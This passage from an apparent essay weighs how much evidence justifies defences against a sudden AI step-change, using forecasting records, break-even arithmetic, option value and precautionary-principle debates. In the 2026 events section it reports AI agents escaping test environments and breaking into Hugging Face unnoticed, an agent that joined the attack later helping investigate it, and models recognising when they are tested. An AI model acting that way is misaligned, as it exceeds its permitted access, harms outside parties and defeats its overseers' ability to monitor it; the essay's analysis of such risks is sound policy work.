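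A police stop requires less evidence than a conviction because a mistaken stop delays an innocent person for a few minutes, while a mistaken conviction may imprison them for years. Similarly, requiring AI laboratories to report accidents takes less evidence to justify than a long ban on training new models. Nobody can judge whether the evidence is strong enough without knowing which measure it is meant to support and what harm that measure could do.

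Courts also care about the weight of evidence. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The chance that any one spectator got in without paying is 50.1%, but most people think it would be wrong to make a randomly chosen spectator pay damages, because none of the evidence is about that person. The history of jumps in other technologies is general evidence of this kind, while a measurement inside an AI laboratory is closer to testimony about a particular spectator. But the objection to relying on statistics alone is weaker when nobody is being blamed. Insurers use them to set premiums for houses, and someone deciding whether to build a defence is more like an insurer than a judge.

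### The smoke-filled room

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that evidence would never prompt people to act on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the whole range of human mental work) in the way they expected. He started from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete questionnaires in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. When a student sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, the rate fell to 10%.

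On Yudkowsky's reading, each student wanted to look calm, saw that the others looked calm and concluded that nothing was wrong. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that the others have heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He expected no advance in AI to work like that. When a machine does something impressive, people can always conclude that the task was easier than it looked, as many did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Researchers also tend to judge how far off a goal is by whether they can see how to reach it with today's tools, and they may not see a way until shortly before someone succeeds. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903.

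Yudkowsky suggested a test for people who say they are too uncertain to act. They imagine that everyone, themselves included, gives advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and agrees on what to do about it. If they would then feel comfortable acting, their hesitation was about other people's opinions. This is a good test of motives, but it can't show that the 50% estimate is right.

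Grace (2021) replied that fire alarms don't work that way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the experiment that added an alarm, people surrounded by calm actors still stayed in their seats. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and left readily when a person in a vest told them to. Grace thinks alarms help mainly by waking people who are asleep, making it unpleasant to stay, and giving nervous people something to point to besides their own judgement. In schools and dormitories, an authority has also decided beforehand that everyone must leave when one rings.

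Grace accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but thinks it slows the response to a danger without stopping it. One person asks whether anyone else smells something, another goes to look, and concern spreads or fades. People have come to worry about many risks this way, without a decisive event. She admits the process doesn't look obviously adequate for AI.

Grace's most useful point is that people build fire alarms and set the rules for them long before there is a fire, when being cautious embarrasses nobody. If AI has no alarm, that may be partly because no institution has installed one. Grace and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less about whether signs of advances in AI will be ambiguous than about whether people can organise a response to them quickly enough.

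### The events of 2026

Three events that year could count as an alarm. OpenAI staff noticed AI agents breaking out of test environments as early as May, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week later. Anthropic announced a broadly similar incident within about a week of OpenAI's announcement, and PBS reports that both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring.

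The attack is strong evidence that a leading developer can fail to notice what its own systems are doing, which matters a great deal for warning time. It is much weaker evidence that a step-change is coming, because steadily improving agents would sooner or later become capable of such an attack without one. The evidence is also limited by how it was gathered. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research had six days to study more than 70,000 messages and files, and they relied on AI agents to do it, including one that had taken part in the attack. They told Axios that they did not think that agent had deceived them, but that they had no way to confirm this.

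The public reacted far more strongly in September, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend. He agreed with Coxon about the danger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Coxon's post soon had more than 115 million views. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how attention rose further when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

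All of this showed the public what some insiders believed and made the belief easier to repeat, but it added no measurement of what AI could do. Grace had expected something like this. In 2021 she wrote that a famous scientist declaring AI a problem would be more like a fire alarm than a new technical result would be.

A public statement about the dangers of Anthropic's work did not stop investors from buying its shares. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, a day after the statement's release, and raised a record sum of more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. The buyers may have accepted the warning, since a company might become enormously valuable for the same reasons that make its product dangerous.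 Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* judged that the American elections that month favoured candidates who supported regulating AI.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, also in November, reached fewer people but changed specialists' forecasts. Mowshowitz writes that it led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports on experts who think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as next year.

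Concern in 2026 therefore grew in stages, much as Grace described, and produced some action at each stage. Yudkowsky's main claim, however, was that experts' uncertainty would stay much the same until very shortly before the change, and nobody can check that without knowing when the change will come. The shift among specialists in November means either that he was wrong or that the change was then very near.

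### The record of the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is an unusually good test of how far to trust forecasts because it publishes numerical predictions and then grades them. Its April 2025 scenario, AI 2027, described AI taking over programming and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Data available by July raised the estimate to about 75%.

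The average includes some predictions that were too high and others that were too low. The scenario predicted that the best score on a standard programming benchmark would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted, while its yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The grade also depends on the method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, with a median of 84%. Progress on one important measure, the length of programming tasks AI can complete, was either on schedule or a third slower than predicted, depending on whether the comparison corrects an error in the group's original graph.

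At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise to superintelligence would have come between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters expected slower growth in compute and staff, so they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Nine months later, they calculated from METR's findings that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its rate without AI, which put the world five months ahead of the original scenario instead of behind it (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

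Everyone in the group now thinks that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

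Even their most aggressive forecast from August gave a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. A surprise of that size can mean that either the forecasting model or the new measurement is wrong. If the chance was 4% and METR would detect a real speed-up 90% of the time, the probability that the reported speed-up is real depends on how often METR would report one by mistake. It is 27% if METR would make that mistake 10% of the time, and 65% if it would do so 2% of the time. These error rates are invented, but they show that the forecasters had to trust METR's estimate much more than their own model to move as far as they did. They may well have been right to, since METR had seen data that they hadn't. Lifland and colleagues treat the surprise as a failure of the model, although they could not establish what had gone wrong with it.

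The forecasters expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred, and they now think their August 2026 forecast was too slow. Because they have erred in both directions, readers should widen the range on both sides rather than add a year or two to every date. Their 2027 forecast should lead planners to take an arrival within months seriously, while still leaving a substantial chance that nothing comparable arrives this decade.

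Asking more experts does not remove the problem. In a survey of 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading conferences in 2015, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Researchers who were instead asked when every occupation could be automated gave 121 years. The two questions are nearly the same, so a gap of 77 years suggests that the researchers had very little evidence for either answer.

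### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to gather and assess. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work or do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage.

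Their own report illustrates the difficulty. It came out in February 2026 and covers research published before December 2025. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a figure from December 2025 would be too low by a factor of eight a year later.

The public evidence about a step-change could get worse even as the change becomes more likely. Bengio and colleagues note that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Coxon called this "just a daily fact" of working with them. Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

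As a partial solution, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2025 that governments use policy to produce the evidence they lack. Governments would encourage both developers and trusted outsiders to test models before release. Companies would have to disclose more about their safety practices, and someone would track the harm models do in use. Researchers who probe models in good faith would get legal protection, since many companies' terms of service discourage this work. The group also warned that calls for more evidence can become an excuse for doing nothing, as when the tobacco industry exploited inconclusive studies.

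These measures are especially useful while people disagree about the forecast. Someone who puts the chance of a step-change at 50% and someone who puts it at 7.5% can both want to know whether AI research is speeding up, and neither has to concede anything before it is measured. Suppose a test is four times more likely to give a positive result if a step-change is near, and four times more likely to give a negative one if it isn't. The person at 50% would move to 80% after a positive result or 20% after a negative one, which may be enough to change what they are willing to fund.

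Tracking harm after release works for fraud or faulty medical advice, where many small cases can accumulate before a large one. It would reveal little about a feedback loop inside a laboratory, because the most important models there may not have been released. Outsiders would need to inspect the work as it happens, and even then a test that misses a dangerous ability could give everyone false confidence.

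### Insiders and echoes

The people with the best evidence about the loop work for the companies that would profit from it. METR had more access to Anthropic than outsiders normally get, but Lorica notes that METR's use of internal systems and unreleased models was still restricted. METR had the right to disclose when redactions hid something important, and did so. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure which were right. Publishing all of it would help sceptics judge METR's reasoning but might not settle the argument.

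Rapid progress appeals to a company's investors but may also lead regulators to ask for more safeguards. In August, Anthropic claimed a speed-up below 2. METR calculated that one of the main indicators behind that claim implied 1.97 and, according to Brinsa, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models then in question posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

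A statement is more credible when the speaker gives something up to make it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of his shares, though he still had shares in OpenAI. His departure is good evidence that he is sincere but adds little evidence that he is right, because a sincere person can misread the same data everyone else has, and Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months.

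Agreement among experts has a similar weakness when they all learned from the same source. If a reader again starts at 50%, one piece of evidence that is four times likelier if the step is near raises their credence to 80%, and a second, independent piece of the same strength raises it to about 94%. If the second piece only repeats the first, their credence should stay at 80%. Many forecasts moved together after METR's November assessment, and a reader who counted each one as independent evidence would soon be almost certain because of a single investigation.

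The AI Futures Project's methods overlap in the same way. Nearly all the methods it lists give a date between early 2027 and mid-2028, but one keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, another extends a graph that Anthropic published, and two use people's own reports of how much AI helps them. Much of the other evidence also comes from METR, whose staff helped investigate both the July attack and Anthropic's research. Their competence is a reason to listen to them, but it doesn't make their findings independent.

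To check whether evidence is independent of METR, we can ask what an expert would have forecast if METR had published nothing. Epoch AI's finding of faster progress in April is independent, since it came earlier and from another organisation. The AI Futures Project's change of forecast in November is mostly not independent, because its members had expected slower progress three months before and named METR's assessment as their largest single reason for changing.

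### What would change the suspicion

On the evidence up to December 2026, a credence of around 50% in a step-change within a few years is reasonable for someone who finds METR's judgement reliable, and a much lower one is reasonable for someone who discounts evidence they can't see. Several observations would bring these two people closer together:

| Observation | Effect on the suspicion | Who would see it first |
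|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors find a similar speed-up from AI at a second laboratory | Raises it, because the data are new | The assessors |
| Experts adopt research plans that AI designed without help | Raises it, because judgement has been AI's weak point | Laboratory staff |
| Progress falls back to its old pace while training compute keeps growing | Lowers it, because the recent gain looks temporary | Laboratory staff, then the public |
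| Extra compute for experiments turns out to explain most of the speed-up | Lowers it, because AI labour did less than METR thought | Laboratory staff |
| Laboratories keep competing for human researchers throughout 2027 | Lowers it, because AI can't yet replace them | The public |

The AI Futures Project's forecast will be tested at the end of 2027, but only if nobody deliberately slows AI development. If someone does, people who doubted the forecast could claim that the precaution was unnecessary.

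The strongest evidence would be a laboratory handing all its research over to AI and then progressing faster, which would convince nearly any sceptic allowed to see it. But by then AI would already be doing the research without people, and a defence that takes two years to build would have to have been started two years earlier to be ready.

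## When a suspicion is strong enough to act on

How much suspicion justifies building a defence before the evidence is in depends on what the defence costs and how much harm it would prevent.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a step-change would cause a loss of L, and a defence that costs C would remove a share e of that loss. If the probability of the step-change is p, the expected loss is pL without the defence and p(1 − e)L with it. The defence saves p × e × L on average, so it is worth buying when

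p > C/(eL).

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability. As an illustration, suppose a defence costs $10 billion and would remove 5% of a $2 trillion loss. It would save $100 billion if the step-change came, so the break-even probability is 10%. The defence is therefore worth buying for someone who thinks the step-change is 50% likely, but not for a sceptic who puts it at 7.5%.

Many defences are useful even if no step-change comes. Better computer security, for instance, also keeps out ordinary thieves. If the same defence were worth $6 billion whether or not a step-change came, its net cost would be $4 billion and the break-even probability would fall to 4%, low enough that the sceptic should buy it too without changing their mind about AI.

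A step-change might do little damage or a lot of good, so L has to be an average over the ways it could turn out. If only one in four step-changes led to the $2 trillion disaster and the rest did no harm, L would be $500 billion and the break-even probability 40%. Two people who agree can still quote very different probabilities if one means the chance of the step-change and the other means the chance of the disaster.

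The rule is too strict for very large losses. It treats losing a whole house as no worse than a hundred losses of 1% of a house. But householders pay more for fire insurance than they can expect to get back in claims, because they could not easily recover from losing everything at once. A country has the same reason to spend somewhat more than the rule allows on protection against a loss it could not absorb.

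### When the inputs are guesses

Nobody knows e or L precisely, and the answer moves a great deal with both. For the $10 billion defence, with no side benefits, the break-even probabilities are:

| Share of the loss removed | Loss of $500 billion | Loss of $2 trillion | Loss of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | never worth it | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% | 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

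A planner who can't choose between the rows should average the savings, not the break-even probabilities. Suppose e is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, and L is $2 trillion. The defence would save either $20 billion or $180 billion, which averages $100 billion, so the break-even probability is still 10%. Averaging the two break-even probabilities, 50% and about 6%, would give 28% and lead the planner to turn down defences worth having.

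The opposite mistake is to multiply an average e by an average L when the two are linked. A safeguard that stops a careless amateur may hardly slow down a hostile state or a very capable AI system, so defences may work worst when the stakes are highest. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, the defence removes 1% of a $3.5 trillion loss, and in the other it removes 9% of a $500 billion loss. The averages are still 5% and $2 trillion, which multiply to $100 billion. But the defence saves $35 billion in the first case and $45 billion in the second, an average of $40 billion, so the break-even probability rises from 10% to 25%. Measuring e in small incidents and taking L from the worst case will overstate the value of the defence.

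### Lead time

A defence also has to be ready before the danger arrives. If it takes three years to build and a clear warning comes one year before the danger, people who start at the warning will finish two years late. To finish in time, they have to start two years before the warning, when they have only a suspicion. In general, the head start they need is the time the defence takes to build minus the warning time.

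The rule should therefore use the probability that the step-change comes while the defence is working. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a step-change within ten years, and a quarter of that chance, 5 percentage points, falls in the first three years. A defence that takes three years to build can help only with the remaining 15%.

People can often shorten the time needed to build a defence by doing the design, legal work and hiring in advance, which costs much less than the whole defence. Suppose spending $1 billion now would cut the remaining construction time from three years to one. The builders could then wait for a warning before spending the other $9 billion. If the warning always comes a year ahead and is never false, this plan breaks even when the probability of a step-change is 1.1%, compared with 10% for building everything at once. If there is also a false alarm in a tenth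 of the cases where no step-change is coming, the break-even probability rises to 2.1%. Preparing to build is therefore worthwhile even when the suspicion is far too weak to justify building. The plan fails if the danger arrives without warning, as it might if AI sped up its own development unseen inside a laboratory.

### The value of waiting

Waiting has its own advantages when people expect to learn something. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked this out in 1974, and Claude Henry did so independently the same year. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains their argument with the example of a forest that the owner can either preserve or clear for farming. Clearing is permanent. The owner knows what the crops will be worth but not what the forest will be worth later, since it might contain a valuable plant that nobody has studied yet.

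Suppose clearing the forest now brings in 40 in this period and 40 in the next, a total of 80. Preserving it brings in 20 now and, with equal chances, either 100 or nothing later, an average total of 70. An owner who must decide today clears the forest. An owner who can wait collects 20 now, finds out what the forest is worth, and then keeps it if the answer is 100 or clears it for 40 if the answer is nothing. The average total is then 20 + (100 + 40)/2 = 90, which is 10 more than from clearing the forest today.

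In symbols, the value of waiting is

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]),

where A and B are what the two choices turn out to be worth and E means the average over what might happen. Someone who waits picks the better choice in each case, and someone who commits now has to pick one for all cases. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the difference can never be negative and does not depend on any dislike of risk. He also shows that it is the same quantity investors use to value the right to put off building a factory.

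The forest example seems to favour caution because the cautious choice there also keeps both options open. Building a defence may instead close off an option, since spending $10 billion on a facility with no other use is as permanent as clearing a forest. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a step-change is coming, that the defence would save $100 billion if it does, and that everyone will know within a year. Building now has an average net value of $10 billion. Waiting, and building only if the danger is real, is worth 20% of $90 billion, or $18 billion.

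That comparison assumes the late defence works as well as an early one. If some of the damage happens during a year's delay and the late defence saves only $60 billion, the two plans are equally good. If it saves less than that, building now is better. The threshold is much higher for a defence that people can undo. If they could recover $8 billion of the cost on learning that no step-change was coming, building now would be worth $16.4 billion, and waiting would be better only if the late defence saved more than $92 billion.

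There is therefore reason to act early when the harm would be permanent, and to wait when the defence would be. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) describes a case where failing to act is the irreversible choice. People who stop polluting a lake and then learn that it was never in danger can start again. If they keep polluting and the lake passes a threshold, a less desirable species may replace the trout, which may not return even when the water is clean. Stolen or published model weights are like the lake, because nobody can recall every copy. A new surveillance agency may be more like the cleared forest, if the officials and firms that depend on it resist closing it.

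Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, weighs the two kinds of permanence against each other. In his example, a policy that costs $2 billion would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, but in ten years that figure will turn out to be either $10 or $30, with equal chances. A conventional analysis favours acting at once, by $0.5 billion. Waiting ten years and adopting the policy only if the damage is high is better still, by $87 million. This assumes that 2% of the pollution decays each year. If only 1% does, acting at once is better by $162 million.

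In his example, if the later damage will be either nothing or $40 a ton, the advantage of waiting grows to $506 million, even though the average stays the same and the worst case gets worse. A government that waits can still adopt the policy if the news is bad, so the wider range only increases what it saves when the news is good. That reasoning works for a pollutant that builds up over decades but not for a disaster that is over before anyone can respond, so people who apply it to AI have to say which kind of harm they expect.

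The economist Charles Sims writes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often affect the best environmental policy more than irreversible damage does. He then re-examines that finding for a case with an avoidable tipping point.

All of this assumes that people will learn something by waiting. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delaying an action can be better only if people expect to make a better-informed decision later or expect the action to become more worthwhile. They will certainly learn more about what AI models can do. But models increasingly recognise tests, and laboratories don't share their most informative evidence, so people may learn less from a year of waiting than from a year of funding better measurement.

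### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a rule governments use for acting before proof, and people who disagree about it often have different versions of it in mind. Governments agreed in Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* that when the environment faces a threat of serious or irreversible damage, they should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. This weak form of the principle excludes only one bad argument for inaction, and it leaves open which measures count as cost-effective. Anyone who uses the break-even rule already complies with this form.

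In 1998, a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at Wingspread, Wisconsin, went further. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, they held that people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens harm, even before science has established the cause, and that whoever wants to carry out the activity should bear the burden of proof. This strong form does not require the threat to be serious or irreversible, as an article from the Cato Institute notes.

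Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form of the principle leads "in no direction at all". Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so anyone who applies the principle to all risks must reject every option. Applied to AI, it would count against both training a more powerful model, which might cause a catastrophe, and banning such training, which might delay a cure or leave the technology to a less careful country.

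Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some of the risks and overlook the rest. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, remember vivid dangers, and forget that regulation has side effects. He objects to leaving risks out of the calculation, but he does not require proof before acting. He accepts that even a low risk may be enough to justify regulation, and gives spending against terrorism as an example.

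Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form of the principle as a rule about who has to do the research. A firm that must show its product is safe has a reason to find out whether it is. Drug approval works roughly like this, and it has not stopped new drugs from reaching patients, although they do wait longer for good ones. The defence is persuasive where a firm can test whether its product is safe. It is harder to apply to AI, because nobody has a test that could show a very capable model is safe, so a duty to prove safety might amount to a ban.

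The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) answers Sunstein by limiting the principle to catastrophes. He starts from the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option with the best worst case. Used everywhere, maximin is far too timid. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it favours an option worth 7 or 6 over one worth 15 or 5, although the second is much better in one case and only slightly worse in the other. Gardiner therefore uses it only when four conditions hold:

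- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- All the outcomes considered are realistic.

These conditions answer Sunstein's objection that precautions against different risks would block one another, because most risks fail at least one condition and so don't justify precautions. The second condition is the difficult one for AI. A healthy person in a rich country may care little whether AI makes them richer, but someone with a disease that AI might help cure cares a great deal, so the condition fails for them.

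Another drawback of maximin is that, used alone, it would rule out every costly defence that might fail. A case that the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described in 1997 shows why. A lake is dying, and a treatment with some harmful side effects might save it. If the treatment fails, people will have both a dead lake and the side effects. That is the worst possible outcome, so maximin rules out the treatment. Minimising regret, meaning the gap between what people got and the best they could have had, also sounds cautious, but it favours the treatment.

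Daniel Steel gives a different reply to Sunstein in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). He asks people to state how much harm and how much evidence should trigger a precaution, then apply the same standard to the precaution itself. If the precaution also creates a threat that meets the standard, the precautionary principle does not support it. Among the precautions that pass, people should choose the least costly one that works.

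Suppose the standard is a plausible account of how something could cause a catastrophe. Research on AI may meet it. So may a worldwide ban, if there is a plausible account of how enforcing one could start a war. Stronger security for model weights easily passes Steel's test, because nobody has a plausible account of how it could cause a catastrophe. The test prevents the paralysis but still leaves much to judgment, since people can argue about what is plausible as readily as about what is probable.

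Any rule for acting on a suspicion needs a threshold of probability. In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, McClelland (2026) objects that if the estimated probability that an AI system can suffer has a wide margin of error, people cannot tell whether the system is above the threshold for protection, and so cannot confidently apply the rule. This objection is strong against a single threshold for all precautions, but weaker when each measure has its own. Someone who can only say that a step-change has a probability of between 5% and 50% can still approve every defence that is worthwhile at 4% and reject every one that needs at least 60%, which leaves only the measures in between undecided.

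### Accepting a hypothesis

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't just report what is true and leave others to weigh the consequences. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner contrasted a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. A sensible inspector demands much better evidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

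The argument leads to the same arithmetic as before. Let F be the cost of acting when the hypothesis is false, and M the cost of failing to act when it is true. Acting is better when

p > F/(F + M).

For the $10 billion defence, F is the $10 billion wasted if no step-change comes. M is the net saving missed if one does, which is $100 billion minus the $10 billion price, or $90 billion. That gives 10/(10 + 90), the same 10% as before. The more a false alarm costs relative to a missed one, the higher the standard of proof should be.

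The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let whoever faces the decision weigh the consequences. Rudner had tried to answer this in advance by saying that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is. His point is true and shows that values can't be removed entirely, but Jeffrey's advice is still good practice. If a scientist with a low standard of proof calls something "dangerous" and a minister then adds a margin of safety, the same caution is counted twice. Some writers on precaution propose giving extra weight to any evidence of harm. Critics cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warn that this would distort people's beliefs over time. Caution does less damage when it is applied to the decision, because everyone can see how much has been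 added.

Rudner's point also explains why people who accept the same evidence about AI describe it differently. In a comment reposted by Marginal Revolution (2023), Richard Ngo, then on OpenAI's governance team, wrote that he wanted to establish that AI seeking power against people's wishes was a credible scientific hypothesis, not to prove that it would happen. He thought most people who found the hypothesis credible would agree that investigating it should be a priority. That standard is reasonable for a research budget, because a mistaken investigation wastes little, but someone who wanted to halt an industry would need much stronger evidence.

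### Vast losses with tiny probabilities

A weakness of the break-even rule is that a large enough threat seems to justify any expense, because the break-even probability falls towards zero as L grows. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in 2009. In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with a far greater reward. Pascal thinks this extremely unlikely, so the mugger raises the reward until it outweighs the improbability. Pascal, who always follows expected value, hands over the wallet.

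Philosophers disagree about where Pascal goes wrong. One answer is that a promise should become less believable as it gets bigger, so the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. Another is that nothing can be worth an unlimited amount to anyone. A third is that there is an equally small chance that the mugger is testing whether Pascal is foolish enough to pay, and will reward him for refusing. A fourth is to ignore any probability below a threshold such as one in a million, but then the operator of a dangerous plant could divide a year into minutes and ignore the risk in each of them.

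Whichever answer is right, we can check whether an argument for a defence is a mugging by capping L at the size of past disasters and limiting p to what the evidence supports, regardless of the stakes. If the defence still passes, the argument does not need the enormous numbers. The $10 billion example passes at a credence of 20%, with a loss of roughly 2% of one year's world output. An argument fails if it works only by multiplying trillions of future lives by a probability that nobody could distinguish from zero.

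The same check can count against some measures that people propose for AI. Even if the chance of a step-change is 10%, a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the resulting disaster puts us back in Pascal's position, because e is now tiny instead of p.

### Uncertainty as safety

The reverse mistake is to treat ignorance as reassurance. Scott Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). People who commit it reason that a situation is completely uncertain and unpredictable, and "Therefore, it'll be fine." Alexander was attacking the economist Tyler Cowen, whose position includes more than this argument.

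In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Cowen argued that nobody can foresee what AI will bring, just as nobody foresaw the effects of printing when it began. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including human extinction, is unlikely. He also warned that long discussion makes people gloomier than they should be, because destruction is much easier to describe than a complicated world that keeps working.

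Cowen expected AI to bring great upheaval. He supported work on making AI do what people intend, and had funded some of it. His main argument was that the calm decades Americans had grown used to were ending anyway, so nobody could choose "ongoing stasis". He thought a country that held back would face the upheaval without the benefits, and might leave China in the lead. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) adds that people worried about extinction need a more convincing case and are too ready to give up freedom to reduce an uncertain risk. He also challenged them to produce a mathematical model of the danger, according to *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*.

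Alexander tried three ways of turning the agnosticism into an argument for low risk, and illustrated their problems with a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The first uses the historical rate of disaster, but that depends on which history is chosen. The rate is about zero for new inventions, which have never wiped out humanity, and about 100% for the arrival of a more intelligent human species, which replaced the one before it. The second lists a hundred things the aliens could want and gives each a 1% chance, so the answer depends on how many items someone thinks of. The third counts a danger as zero until someone proves it, which Alexander compares with early statements that there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

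Alexander is right on all three, but his replacement rule doesn't work. He writes that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. If each alien ship has only one purpose, the chances that the aliens are missionaries, that they are scientists and that they are hostile can't all be 50%. As with the list of a hundred motives, the answer depends on how people divide up the possibilities. His 33% estimate for human extinction comes from thinking about the particular case, and readers have to judge it by that reasoning.

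He also says little in reply to Cowen's claim that nobody can choose to stand still. If every course is uncertain, the uncertainty gives no reason to prefer either stopping or going ahead, yet Cowen prefers going ahead. He expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably, which is the kind of forecast about a radical technology that he says nobody can make. If he applied his agnosticism evenly, he would have to compare what each measure costs with what it might prevent, which is where the break-even rule starts. He and Alexander may not disagree much about cheap measures, but they do disagree about measures that would slow AI down.

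A strong suspicion avoids both mistakes. It is a probability of several per cent or more, based on evidence other people can check, such as benchmark scores and the record of how research has sped up. It can justify some defences even if the stakes are not astronomical. People who hold it can act despite being very unsure, because some measures will be worthwhile even at their lowest estimate of the probability, while others will not be worthwhile even at their highest.

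### What caution gives up

So far C has included only money spent, but if a defence delays useful AI, C should also include the benefits lost. If AI were about to bring benefits worth $1 trillion a year, a one-year delay would cost $1 trillion even if governments spent nothing on it. To break even at a probability of 50%, the delay would have to prevent $2 trillion of losses if the step-change came. Most of the later benefits would still arrive a year late, but people who died during that year would never receive them.

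The economist Charles Jones works through this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which puts some of the question into mathematics, though he assumes a level of danger where Cowen had wanted a model of where it comes from. In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People can use it for as long as they like and then stop. They should continue as long as another year's growth is worth more to them than the risk, which means as long as

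value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < 10% ÷ 1% = 10.

Jones puts the ratio on the left at about 6 today, which is below 10, so people should start. The ratio rises as they get richer, because they value extra consumption less and life more. They should stop when it reaches 10, and how soon that happens depends on how well-being grows with income. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people are, the ratio does not reach 10 until consumption is 55 times higher. That takes 40 years, by which time the chance that everyone has died is 33%. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling, another common assumption in economic models, the ratio reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer. They should then stop after about four and a half years, having accepted a risk of about 4%.

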